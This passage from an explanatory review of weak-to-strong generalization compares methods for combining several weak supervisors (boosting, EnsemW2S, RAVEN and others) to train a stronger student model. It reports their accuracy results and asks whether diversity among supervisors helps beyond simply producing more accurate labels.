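The method also favours the supervisor that agrees most with the student. If the student mistakes a bird for a fish, the fish specialist may label the picture. The student can then learn finer distinctions within a subject, but it is less likely to learn that it has the wrong subject. Liu and Alahi tested the method only on images and left open whether it works for language.

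### Boosting on earlier mistakes

Boosting trains supervisors one after another, and each one concentrates on the mistakes of those before it. AdaBoost, a standard version, does this by changing how much each training example counts. If a supervisor is wrong on 30% of the examples, AdaBoost multiplies their weight by 7/3. The examples it got wrong then have the same total weight as those it got right, so the next supervisor trains on a weighted set on which the last one would score only 50%.

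Boosting makes the supervisors very different but can make them much less accurate. In Sang and colleagues' experiments, the first three AdaBoost supervisors scored 68.5%, 63.8% and 52%, where guessing would score 50%. With gradient boosting, which trains each model to reduce the error left by the others combined, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 54.2% over five models. Three rounds of gradient boosting still raised the accuracy of the combined labels by one point, to 69.5%, but the largest student's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 67.9%.

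Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *EnsemW2S*, had more success. They first posted their method in October 2024 and later tested it on newer models. It adapts boosting to models that write their answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

1. Fine-tune a supervisor on questions with true answers.
2. Give more weight to the tokens it got wrong, and train the next supervisor on a sample drawn according to these weights.
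3. Stop after five supervisors at most, or as soon as a new one does no better than the model did before fine-tuning.
4. Let the supervisors write the answers to new questions together. For each token, add up their probabilities, multiplied by each supervisor's voting weight, and draw the token from the result.

If e is a supervisor's weighted error rate and e₀ is the error rate of the same model before fine-tuning, its voting weight is

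log[(1 − e)/e] − log[(1 − e₀)/e₀]

A supervisor that is right on 80% of tokens, up from 60% before fine-tuning, gets log 4 − log 1.5, or about 0.98. The same number determines how much the next round emphasizes the supervisor's mistakes. Here their weight grows 2.7-fold, compared with 4-fold under AdaBoost. This smaller increase may be one reason the later supervisors remained useful.

The supervisors in the main tests had 3 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion. The table gives accuracy in per cent on three multiple-choice datasets, two of general questions and one of mathematics:

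| Dataset | Labels, one supervisor | Labels, combined | Student of one supervisor | Student of the committee | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | **58.7** | 59.4 |
| Quartz | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | **88.1** | 88.8 |
| Math-MC | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | **65.0** | 65.9 |

On six harder tests, where the supervisors had trained only on easier questions, the committee's students scored 1.0 to 3.9 points higher than a single supervisor's students. All these students also trained on the true answers that the supervisors had learned from, which students don't do in the usual procedure. Training on those answers alone gave 56.0%, 83.5% and 62.9% on the three datasets in the table, so the committee's labels added 2.1 to 4.6 points.

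Agrawal and colleagues also report gains from ordinary AdaBoost on the science questions where Sang and colleagues found almost none. They chose the number of rounds on a validation set (examples held back for such choices), which would limit the damage from bad later rounds. The method still takes extra compute to run, because every supervisor has to process every token of the answer.

### Different architectures and pretraining

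Supervisors can also start from different pretrained models. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined three or five supervisors from different model families, such as GPT-2, OPT and Pythia. They trained the student to predict the spread of the supervisors' labels, as a stand-in for the range of human opinion, and reported that this improved the student.

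*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of difference between supervisors, using wildlife photographs, tissue slides and satellite images from different places or times than the supervisors' training data. Its method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each supervisor while it trains the student. It starts by weighting the supervisors equally and training only on images where they all agree. Otherwise, the student could put most of the weight on the supervisor most like itself and learn little.

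This table gives average accuracy over the three datasets, in per cent:

| How the supervisors differ | One supervisor | Student of one supervisor | Student of an equal mixture | Student with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed (3 supervisors) | 45.6 | 46.8 | 49.7 | **52.0** |
| Architecture (3 supervisors) | 42.0 | 42.8 | 43.4 | **46.0** |
| Data source (5 or 7 supervisors) | 47.4 | 46.3 | 49.4 | **51.2** |

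An equal mixture gained 0.6 points over a single supervisor when the architectures differed, compared with about 3 points in the other two cases. With 5 or 7 supervisors that differed only in their random seed, learned weights brought the student to about 53%, slightly better than with different data sources. So supervisors that seemed more different did not produce better students here. However, the supervisors' accuracies also varied, and the comparison doesn't measure how much their errors overlapped.

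Jeon and colleagues also tested the earlier methods. With Cui and colleagues' method, the student was less accurate than its supervisors in all seven text-classification settings, where the supervisors came from the same family. With different image architectures, the method did slightly better than an equal mixture, at 44.2%. Liu and Alahi's method beat a single supervisor by 1.8 points on ImageNet. Across five text settings with unfamiliar data, it raised accuracy by 1.4 points in one, lowered it in two and made almost no difference in the other two.

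Pretraining supervisors on different data seems the most promising way to give them different knowledge, and phi-2's unusual training texts may be why it passed on the most complementary knowledge. But models from different families don't necessarily make different mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the effect of model family varied by dataset.

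The fact-checking study also replaced a judge's verdicts with those of a group of models. The gain ranged from 10.0 points for the group with the lowest error consistency with the judge (0.34) to 3.0 points for the group with the highest (0.65). This fits the idea that difference helps, but the comparison covered only six groups and two judges.

No published study seems to vary the supervisors' pretraining data while holding their accuracy fixed. A study could do this by pretraining models of the same size on different texts and fine-tuning each to the same accuracy on the task.

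### Difference or just better labels

In most of these experiments the committee's labels were more accurate than a single supervisor's, so an improvement in the student doesn't show that difference among supervisors helped in any way other than by improving the labels. In Agrawal and colleagues' nine tests, combining supervisors improved the labels by 2.9 points on average and the students by 2.1. The students improved less than the labels in seven of the tests. Better labels could explain all of the students' improvement. Jeon and colleagues also found that a supervisor's accuracy was strongly correlated with its student's, and RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor.

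Separating the two explanations requires comparing students trained on equally accurate labels. Sang and colleagues' results happen to include such a comparison. The committee of 17 small models produced labels that were 68.9% accurate, and the single medium model's labels were 69.4% accurate. The committee's students reached 68.8% and 68.2%, while the medium model's students reached 71.7% and 73.0%. The labels differed by half a point, but the students differed by 2.9 and 4.8 points, gaps too large to attribute to the choice of test questions.

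Inherited error is a likely explanation. Averaging 17 small models mainly removes accidental mistakes, most of which a student filters out anyway, and leaves the ones all small models share. The single medium model probably makes more accidental mistakes but fewer of the shared ones. If so, bagging can improve the labels much more than it improves the student, and a developer would do better to look for supervisors with different systematic mistakes. But the comparison covers only one task, and Sang and colleagues did not measure which errors the students inherited.

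The other studies can't settle the question because Liu and Alahi's specialists and Agrawal and colleagues' boosting both made the labels more accurate as well as more varied. A better test would be to train a large pool of supervisors and form two committees whose combined labels are equally accurate, one with supervisors that make similar mistakes and the other with supervisors that make different ones.

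### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Supervisors that differ from their students may become harder to find. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with those from other developers in its group. On two broad sets of difficult questions, more capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and harder questions did not seem to explain much of it. Preliminary results from Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to undo the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern with a different measure. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and accurate models agreed more often even after accounting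 for developer, architecture and size. Both studies compared models in general use, and Goel and colleagues compared only models of similar capability. A small supervisor and a much larger student may therefore still differ more than these figures suggest, but a developer who replaces a supervisor with a more accurate one should check whether the new one is also more similar to the student.
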